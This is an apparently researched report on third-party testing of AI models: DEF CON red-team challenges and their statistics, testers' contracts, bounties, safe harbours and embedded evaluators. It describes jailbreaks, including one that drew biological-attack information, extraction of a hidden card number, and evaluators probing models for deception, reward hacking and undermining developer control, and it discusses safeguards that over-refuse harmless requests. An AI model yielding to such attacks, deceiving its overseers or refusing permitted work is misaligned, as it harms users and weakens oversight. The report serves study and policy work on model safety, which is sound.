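Some submissions were hard to judge. One challenge was to get a model to call one group of people less valuable than another, and CyberScoop reports that the judges disagreed about a submission in which a model had said that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions. Some thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society, but Chowdhury thought it had ranked people, because who gets to be a doctor isn't random. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the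 cultural background, and he concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' statement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and the judges accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Humane Intelligence published fuller results in an April 2024 transparency report. The acceptance rates below come from that report, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, and the conversation counts come from the slides.

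| What the participant had to get from the model | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| A claim that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| The hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Administrator rights at the fictional company | 1,378 | More than half |
| A false statement about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
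| A claim that one group is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

ITPro Today concludes that it was easy to get the chatbots to make false statements but rather hard to make them break their own rules. The table broadly supports this, except for the credit card and administrator challenges. But the table shows the share of submissions that judges accepted, and participants chose what to submit. Anyone can recognise a wrong sum, but judges may well disagree with a participant who thinks a model has excused child labour. A low rate could therefore mean that the model resisted or that participants and judges had different standards.

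The overall rate is also weak because it averages over eight very different systems. According to the transparency report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra safeguards. Since the data didn't identify the companies, outsiders couldn't separate the results by company, and the average may not describe any of the eight systems.

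### What the success rates can estimate

Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that 2,702 of 17,469 conversations (15.5%) succeeded. This rate estimates how easily a motivated volunteer could produce one of the failures on the organisers' list. A developer deciding on a release would also need to know how often real users try to produce that failure, how much harm results when they succeed, and what the downsides of blocking those attempts would be.

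The event couldn't measure how often ordinary users try to make a model misbehave, because every participant was there to do so. If one in 1,000 ordinary conversations were an attempt, and attempts succeeded as often as they did at DEF CON, a million conversations would include about 155 successes. At the same success rate, if only one in 100,000 were an attempt, there would be one or two.

Counting only deliberate attempts would miss factual errors that people prompt by accident. The transparency report found that people could get false answers just by chatting naturally and mentioning what they already believed, and it warns that innocent users may do the same.

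The success rates are also a poor measure of harm. The credit card number was fake, and an arithmetic error, the easiest failure to produce, often does no damage. A spying guide could do real damage, but only if it contained information that the reader couldn't find with a search engine. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial, and the event had no comparison group working without a model.

The transparency report indicates only that blocking misuse could make models much less useful. It reports that the most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use, and that "it is hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use". A well-known trick that would have been easy to filter failed in all 580 recorded tries. A filter strict enough to stop the approaches that worked would presumably also have blocked many harmless requests, but the organisers didn't collect a sample of harmless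 requests to test this. The overcorrection challenge came closest to measuring excessive caution, but it attracted the fewest conversations of any challenge.

### How the denominator changes the result

Even the ease of producing a failure depends on what the successes are divided by. The same 2,702 accepted submissions give these results:

| Denominator | Number | Accepted submissions per unit |
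|---|---|---|
| Messages, including the models' replies | 164,208 | 1.6% |
| Conversations | 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Submissions | 6,384 | 42.3% |
| People | 2,244 | 1.2 each |

ITPro Today reports 2,702 submissions, but that is the number the judges accepted. The organisers' slides list an acceptance rate of 45.39% and an average of 3.82 conversations per user, but calculating them from the totals on the same slide gives 42.3% and 7.8.

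The figure of 1.2 successes per person doesn't mean that everyone succeeded. The three winners alone had 58 accepted submissions. The published totals don't show how many people succeeded at least once, but a rough estimate is possible. If every conversation had the same chance $p$ of success and everyone had $n$ conversations, the share of people with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.155)^{7.8} \approx 73\%$$

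The true share was probably lower, because skilled people succeed repeatedly and some participants had far fewer than 7.8 conversations. The total of 2,244 participants may also count some people more than once. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023) reports that the winner, a Stanford student called Cody Ho, entered five times. His winning username was "cody3", so he may have had several accounts.

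*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) measured the gap directly on Crucible, a website where people try to break AI models in a series of security challenges. The success rate depended on what was counted. Only 1.97% of individual queries succeeded, but when all of a user's queries on one challenge were counted as a single attempt, 48.79% of attempts succeeded. Counted by user, 58.9% solved at least one challenge.

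Whether a developer should use the rate per person or the rate per query depends on its safeguards. If people can retry as often as they like, the rate per person is a better guide to how many attackers will succeed. The rate per query matters more if the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests. At 1.97% per query, an attacker has only about a 9% chance of succeeding in five independent tries.

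The rate per conversation, which most news coverage used, is harder to apply because conversations vary in effort. Cattell reports that conversations averaged 10.29 turns and accepted ones 8.68. He advises future organisers to limit turns in the easier challenges, so that people try different ideas instead of persisting in one long conversation.

### The 2024 event

In 2024 the organisers wanted participants to prove that a failure was systematic. AI Village explained in its announcement that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, since no model is right every time. A useful report needs a representative set of requests and a measured failure rate.

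The second event, Generative Red Team 2, used one model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, was supposed to filter out harmful requests and answers. Participants received a model card, which describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. They had to find flaws, which the organisers defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

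Some of the card's claims were numerical. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so a single offensive answer didn't contradict it. To disprove such a claim, a participant had to show more failures than chance would explain. If the card allows a failure rate $f$, the probability of seeing at least $k$ failures in $n$ independent tries is

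$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}f^i(1-f)^{n-i}$$

Suppose the model fails two questions out of 20. That is a 10% failure rate, twice what the card allows, but a model that meets the 95% standard would do at least that badly about 26% of the time. With ten failures out of 100, the probability falls to about 3%, which is much stronger evidence that the model misses the standard.

Even with more questions, a participant could produce a misleading result by testing 20 groups of people with 100 questions each and reporting only the worst result. If the model met the standard for all 20 groups, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one showed ten or more failures. AI Village expected this kind of problem and warned that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides".

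Participants could build their reports with Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that runs a set of requests many times and records the results in a standard format. Most used a simpler web page on Crucible instead. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, acted as the developer and judged whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the model card. Participants who disagreed with the panel could appeal to independent experts. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel said that, in short, it would pay for reports that led to a change in the documentation.

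*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' account of the event, reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a review of the convention by DEF CON Franklin and the University of Chicago, puts the payout at $7,850, shared among 48 people, which means most participants earned nothing.

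These totals don't measure how dangerous OLMo was, because the number of flaws depends on the claims made about the model as well as on the model itself. The organisers deliberately made the claims lofty so that participants would have plenty to find. If a developer promised less, its model would have fewer flaws by this definition, even if it gave the same answers.

### Where the judging broke down

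The panel judged 200 reports in two days. Each made a small scientific argument and had to be reviewed like a short paper. The panel sent most of them back at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a kind of failure the panel already knew about, rather than a systematic flaw.

To keep people interested, the panel introduced two rewards on the first day, $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks.

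McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples. He then earned some $50 rewards, but was frustrated again when the rules changed. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he left with $2,350, almost a third of the total payout. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 rewards. His case supports paying something for small findings, up to a limit.

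The panel also found that it had misunderstood the system it was defending. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software only asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo didn't always comply. The panel had expected a guaranteed refusal. Many reports therefore reflected the way the organisers had connected the two models. Participants couldn't see this, so they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the model, the filter or the connection. A company that kept such details from its testers would get similarly ambiguous reports.

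More rules wouldn't have settled some of the other disputes, because the same answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and some content is illegal or taboo in one country and normal in another. The judges struggled to grade examples in Japanese and Korean, so they began to require English, which made the work manageable but excluded failures that occur only in other languages. They also needed legal and chemical knowledge, and were lucky to have suitable experts nearby. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

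### The winner's account

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single submission. He described the event in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He earned his first reward for a jailbreak that got information about a biological attack. The next day, the panel asked for systematic flaws. He didn't understand how these differed from jailbreaks, so he asked an organiser, and came away thinking that his real target was the model card.

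The card had no information on whether the model was suitable for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT, so he asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, and it confidently described their contents. He submitted eight requests that reliably produced this result, with statistics. The judges said he was close to a larger reward but needed 20 different requests, so he wrote 12 more.

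The organisers changed the card to warn that the model might accidentally give professional advice and that users shouldn't rely on it in place of a qualified professional. The report showed that OLMo was unsuitable for a whole category of work, whereas most jailbreaks show only that a model sometimes misbehaves. The problem appeared without any special effort to defeat the safeguards, which makes the report more relevant to ordinary users.

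However, the discovery was partly a product of the set-up. According to McGregor and colleagues, the participants hadn't seen other documentation that already ruled out legal advice. They also say that the new warning substantially reduces the chance of harm to responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the warning didn't change the model's answers, and lawyers who don't check whether the cases they cite exist probably don't read model cards.

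### Criticisms and the organisers' answers

One criticism of the first event is that it produced more publicity than knowledge. Later in August 2023, before the analysis was finished, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way to find new risks. Two years later, the organisers said in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 event had not led people to discover unknown flaws. The organisers' judgement is more credible because they had seen the data and had reason to present their event as a success. In a 2024 talk summarised by tl;dr sec, Cattell also called the event "misnamed" because much of what people call AI red teaming involves no adversary.

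The testing was also shallow. The Taipei Times (2023) wrote that such a controlled event was "only scratching the surface". Participants had less than an hour and knew almost nothing about the systems. They had what professional evaluators call black-box access, meaning they could only send messages. The 2024 rules produced better evidence but did not give participants deeper access. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that participants lacked tools for automated searches and for attacks that use a model's weights, even though OLMo's weights were public.

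Publication was also slow. The organisers had promised the transparency report for February 2024, but it appeared in April, almost eight months after the event. By then, as ITPro Today noted, newer models might already have resisted the simpler tricks. Outsiders couldn't check this by repeating a test on the next version, because the organisers had hidden the models' identities. Employees of two participating companies, Google and Cohere, were among the report's authors, and all the partners saw it before publication, although the authors say they did the analysis independently.

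The organisers responded in 2024 by promising to publish every report, appeal and model response soon after the event, and AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains the raw data. They could publish this much because OLMo was an open model whose developer had few secrets to protect. OLMo was also less capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model the year before. The public therefore got complete results in 2024, but about a weaker model than the leading ones covered by the restricted 2023 results.

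The best defence of public red teaming is that a crowd knows things a company's staff may not. At the 2023 event, a German-speaking student found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who runs a cultural non-profit in Oklahoma, asked about a figure from the state's early history and got a flattering portrait that left out the figure's part in passing racist laws. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that companies can't do red teaming at this scale internally. These are good reasons to invite a crowd to look for neglected problems, but the crowd's success rate still doesn't measure risk.

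DEF CON's own review of the 2024 convention was harsher. Its discussion, headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", argued that a collection of impressive hacks hadn't made systems secure. In the same publication, Cattell wrote that meaningful public red teaming is impossible without documentation of what models are supposed to do. He wanted outside testing to continue, but with developers writing better model cards and running permanent programmes for receiving reports, as software companies do for security flaws.

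### What later DEF CON events did differently

For 2025, AI Village planned Generative Red Team 3, in which participants would earn money by showing that an evaluation was incomplete or contained errors. In 2024 it had assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's model card were accurate, and found that faulty ones could give false assurance. AI Village also admitted that companies had struggled to use the findings of its first two events at scale. The plan addressed a real weakness, but it is unclear whether the organisers carried it out. In mid-2026 AI Village still had a notice on its website that the event would run online "in about a month", and it doesn't appear to have published any results.

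Other contests at DEF CON in 2025 treated AI mainly as a tool for defenders. The convention hosted the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where competing AI systems had to find and repair flaws. Google and Airbus ran a competition in which people used AI in security work (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025, *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33*).

By 2025, large-scale public attacks on models had moved online. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 unnamed models and succeeded about 62,000 times, a 3.4% success rate (Gray Swan, 2025). This isn't comparable with the 15.5% success rate from 2023, because the 2025 contest tested agents rather than chatbots and lasted a month instead of 50 minutes.

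By August 2026, AI Village had no chatbot red-teaming event on its DEF CON programme. In its main contest, *HalCTF*, participants wrote agents that tried to break into isolated practice systems, which the participants weren't allowed to touch themselves. All the agents used models from a central service, so a team with expensive hardware had no advantage. The contest tested how well people could use a model to attack other systems, whereas the 2023 event tested whether they could make a model misbehave. The convention's keynote panel, with speakers from Anthropic and Google, discussed how to balance the rules for defenders and adversaries.

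## The organisations and rules behind third-party misuse evaluations

The volunteers at DEF CON tested models for a weekend, under rules written for the event. Most of the outside evidence considered in release decisions comes from a smaller group of organisations that test one model after another, on terms they negotiate with each developer. If those terms mean that the developer pays the tester or must approve publication, readers have less reason to trust a report that finds nothing wrong, even though the tester may be entirely honest.

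The table shows the usual arrangement for each type of tester, though individual contracts differ.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who can hold back results | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute | The government, and the developer for its own secrets | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; safeguards |
| Non-profits | Donors, governments, sometimes developers | Mostly the non-profit | The developer, if the model is unreleased | Biological dangers (SecureBio); what models can do unaided (METR) |
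| Security firms | Usually the developer | The firm, within an agreed scope | The developer, if the model is unreleased | Cyberattacks |
| Bounty hunters | The developer, for each accepted finding | The developer, through the bounty's rules | Usually the developer | Security flaws and jailbreaks |
| Academics without an agreement | Universities and research funders | The researcher | Nobody, but the developer can close the account | The public version and its safeguards |

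### Government institutes

The British government set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Because taxpayers fund both, a developer can't punish an unwelcome finding by ending a contract.

Governments can also test things that private evaluators can't. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. An evaluator has to know whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct to judge whether it is dangerous, and a government may know this but not want to tell the company. But a government can also keep the result secret, in which case the public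 learns only that a test took place.

AISI depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic was able to release Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The dispute between the American and British governments later that month showed that AISI needs more than the developer's cooperation.

### Non-profits and security firms

SecureBio is the non-profit that works most directly on misuse. It tests what models know about biology that could help someone cause an outbreak, and its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations that OpenAI used for GPT-5. METR mainly studies whether developers might lose control of their models, but its measurements of how long models can work unaided also matter for misuse, because a model that can work for hours could help an attacker as well as a software company.

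METR is funded mostly by donations. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still relies on free use of developers' models for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could probably pay for some of this use with the new funding, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to provide it.

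The same page discloses two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incidents give some support to developers who worry about testers' security, though stealing a key to public models is much less serious than stealing a model.

Security firms such as Irregular sell their expertise. OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but a firm that depends on repeat business still has a reason to keep the client happy. Working for several developers reduces that pressure because losing one matters less, though it doesn't help much if the same kind of finding would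 annoy them all.

### Bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bounties by early 2024. These mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a way into someone else's account, and left out ways of getting dangerous answers from the model.

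Developers have since offered bounties for jailbreaks as well. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In these contests the developer writes the questions and judges the entries, so it learns how hard its safeguards are to break but not whether the answers would have helped an attacker. An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the people able to break them may have chosen better-paid work.

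### What the contracts let testers publish

Under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, testers need approval, and their results also stay confidential if the company hasn't released the version they tested by the proposed date of publication. Testers can avoid this second restriction for the released version by waiting for the launch. But developers don't normally release helpful-only versions, so the results that best show what a model could do for an attacker stay confidential even after the launch.

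In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the release decision is long past and the model is probably obsolete. In another, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester may be unable to tell readers what kinds of information it had to withhold.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. These reports are good evidence that the company lets testers publish, but they can't show whether it has ever refused permission, or whether testers leave things out because they expect a refusal.

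METR negotiated a better arrangement for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. According to METR, each company got a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. A company could therefore withhold evidence that would have made a conclusion convincing, but couldn't change the conclusion itself. The OpenAI excerpts don't guarantee that protection.

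### Testing without an agreement

Most academics who test a commercial model do not negotiate an agreement with the company. They open an account and accept the terms of service, which they may break almost as soon as they start sending requests. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The companies wrote these rules to deter people who want to cause harm, but a researcher testing whether a safeguard works has to try to get past it, just as an attacker would.

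The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generator company, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, after he investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". A suspension without a refund can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked their credit card and email address.

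A ban probably deters honest researchers more than it deters attackers. An academic works under their own name and may need the account for several other projects, while an attacker can use a false name and loses only the account. Few researchers could be sure of a fair hearing if they were banned. Of the seven developers whose policies the paper compares, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing the rules against them.

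Lawsuits are a less immediate threat but a more frightening one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. Neither law was written with language models in mind, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on a model is legally complicated. But OpenAI had already argued that the *New York Times*' research into its model amounted to hacking, when it tried to have the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. Researchers without a legal department might reasonably avoid work that could draw a similar accusation, because they can't be sure how a court would rule.

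These risks influence which models and dangers researchers choose to study. According to the paper, most independent red teaming had focused on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own machines without an account to lose, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Some researchers also chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones. If a model has few published jailbreaks, its safeguards may be strong, or its developer may close accounts quickly. A company comparing its record with a rival's can easily confuse these two explanations.

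The paper doesn't establish how common these problems are. Its account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and it omits the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. The paper notes that its sample excludes anyone who was too worried to do the research at all, so it could understate the problem. The sample could also overstate the problem, because people who have had trouble with a company have more reason to join such discussions.

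### The proposed safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Software companies often make one to security researchers, and the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to make two such promises. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue, would treat the research as authorised, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

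In return for a company's promise not to sue, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could still be prosecuted, because a company can't grant immunity from criminal charges and some material is illegal to generate whatever the purpose.

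The value of a safe harbour depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would have to rely on the same company to judge their good faith. Longpre and colleagues therefore treat an independent standard of good faith as the most important condition.

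One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, however, protection depends on what people did, which the company or a court can examine afterwards, so someone who broke the rules would gain nothing by claiming it. This is convincing for a model that produces insults or reproduces a film still, but less so for biological weapons, because a later finding of bad faith doesn't take back what the person learned. A safe harbour wouldn't switch off any safeguards, though, so the added danger comes from accounts that a company leaves open or reopens because of it.

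To limit that danger, the paper suggests letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own traceable keys to the model and would be accountable for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to social media data. The proposal would help academics at recognised institutions much more than independent hobbyists. It would also work badly if the companies chose only friendly institutions.

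More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the scope was still unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors, concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, even though many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The EU Code of Practice, published later in 2025, bans retaliation, which commits its signatories to something close to a safe harbour.

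A complete safe harbour would protect researchers but would not give them better access, so they would still be testing the public version of a model with its safeguards on.

In 2025, Longpre and many of the same colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what happens after somebody finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone they affect. The shared system is the main addition to the safe harbour. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. Publishing the jailbreak would alert all the developers, but also attackers. For decades, ordinary software has had bodies that coordinate this kind of disclosure.

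### Attempts at common standards

Two evaluators can give the same model different tests, with different amounts of help, and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that technical standards for them didn't exist.

Its report sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating the tests or examining the methods and reasoning. In the report's example, a test meant to measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon might instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. A hacking exercise may similarly reward skill at puzzles more than skill at breaking into real systems. In robustness assessments, outsiders apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation,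 they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks.

These distinctions help readers interpret a developer's claim that outsiders "tested" its model. An assessor who reruns the developer's test with the same questions can catch scoring mistakes, but may reproduce any flaw in the test itself. An assessor who only reviews methods can notice that a test asks the wrong question, but can't catch errors that arise when the test is run. Contractors who supplement the developer's team may do excellent work without checking the developer's own. Only robustness assessments can readily find a danger the developer never thought to look for.

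The Forum's report describes what its members do and sets no requirements. It says developers should bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer decide when and how deeply outsiders test. For models far from a dangerous threshold, it suggests targeted confirmation may be enough. That is a sensible way to save effort if the developer knows where the threshold is, but the evidence for that usually comes from the developer's own tests.

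The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has drafted its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including its independence, the evaluator's access and what the public is told. It complements the levels of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which cover what a tester receives in much more detail than whether the tester is free to report it. A shared minimum also strengthens a small organisation's position in negotiations, because the organisation can refuse worse terms without seeming unusually difficult. But this works only if other evaluators refuse them too, because otherwise a developer can look for a tester who accepts them.

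### The dispute over who tests first

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

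That reason is plausible for models that are good at finding software flaws. If a model can break into American government systems, the government will want to fix those systems before more people can use the model. But AISI is a small, closely watched group of users in an allied country, and the companies were about to sell the models to the public. Delaying AISI made sense only if the US review finished before the general release.

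A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the government hadn't enforced it consistently, because AISI had tested several American models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The Trump administration's June export-control order had already shown that it was willing to intervene in a release.

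Some outside testing continued. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out. METR, a private American organisation, could therefore see the model before launch, while AISI, an allied government's institute, apparently couldn't. METR mostly looks for dangers other than misuse, so its work doesn't replace AISI's misuse testing. AISI could still test the public version, as any customer can, but by then it was too late for its findings to affect the initial release.

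The restriction didn't last long. In October, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting, reported that the administration had reversed its decision and developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the public knows of both the request and the reversal mainly through newspapers' sources. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change of attitude. The reversal allowed companies to cooperate with AISI again, but they are still free to refuse, so AISI's position is as weak as before.

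### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Most of this work concerns how the models behave, such as whether they deceive their developers, more than what a criminal could get them to do. It matters here mainly because it tests whether a company will let outsiders see its internal evidence and report on it freely.

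Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and a tester given only the model can't check those. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

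Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. How serious this limit is depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "sensitive". Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio's involvement is the most relevant to misuse because it works on biological dangers.

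Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well. Whether it meets the operational one is more debatable, because it uses Anthropic's models for free.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

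Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, and the promise of publication without a veto answers part of the criticism. METR has also published work that was awkward for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development had prompted concern in the field and calls for regulation. But the argument about authority still stands, because Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the invitation. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

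OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged employee-like access in September, after Anthropic made the same promise. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking at whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

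Critics told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to warn an evaluator about something. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

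In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four organisations are credible, but he says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem fair. Six weeks is still longer than most outside testers have had with a model before release, and Transluce will work on OpenAI's premises and examine its internal tests.

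The evaluators are also fairly open about their limits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, warned that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions it worked under and what it could not examine. This is a real concession, because the contract excerpts OpenAI has published make an agreement's terms confidential.

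## Estimating how much a model helps an attacker

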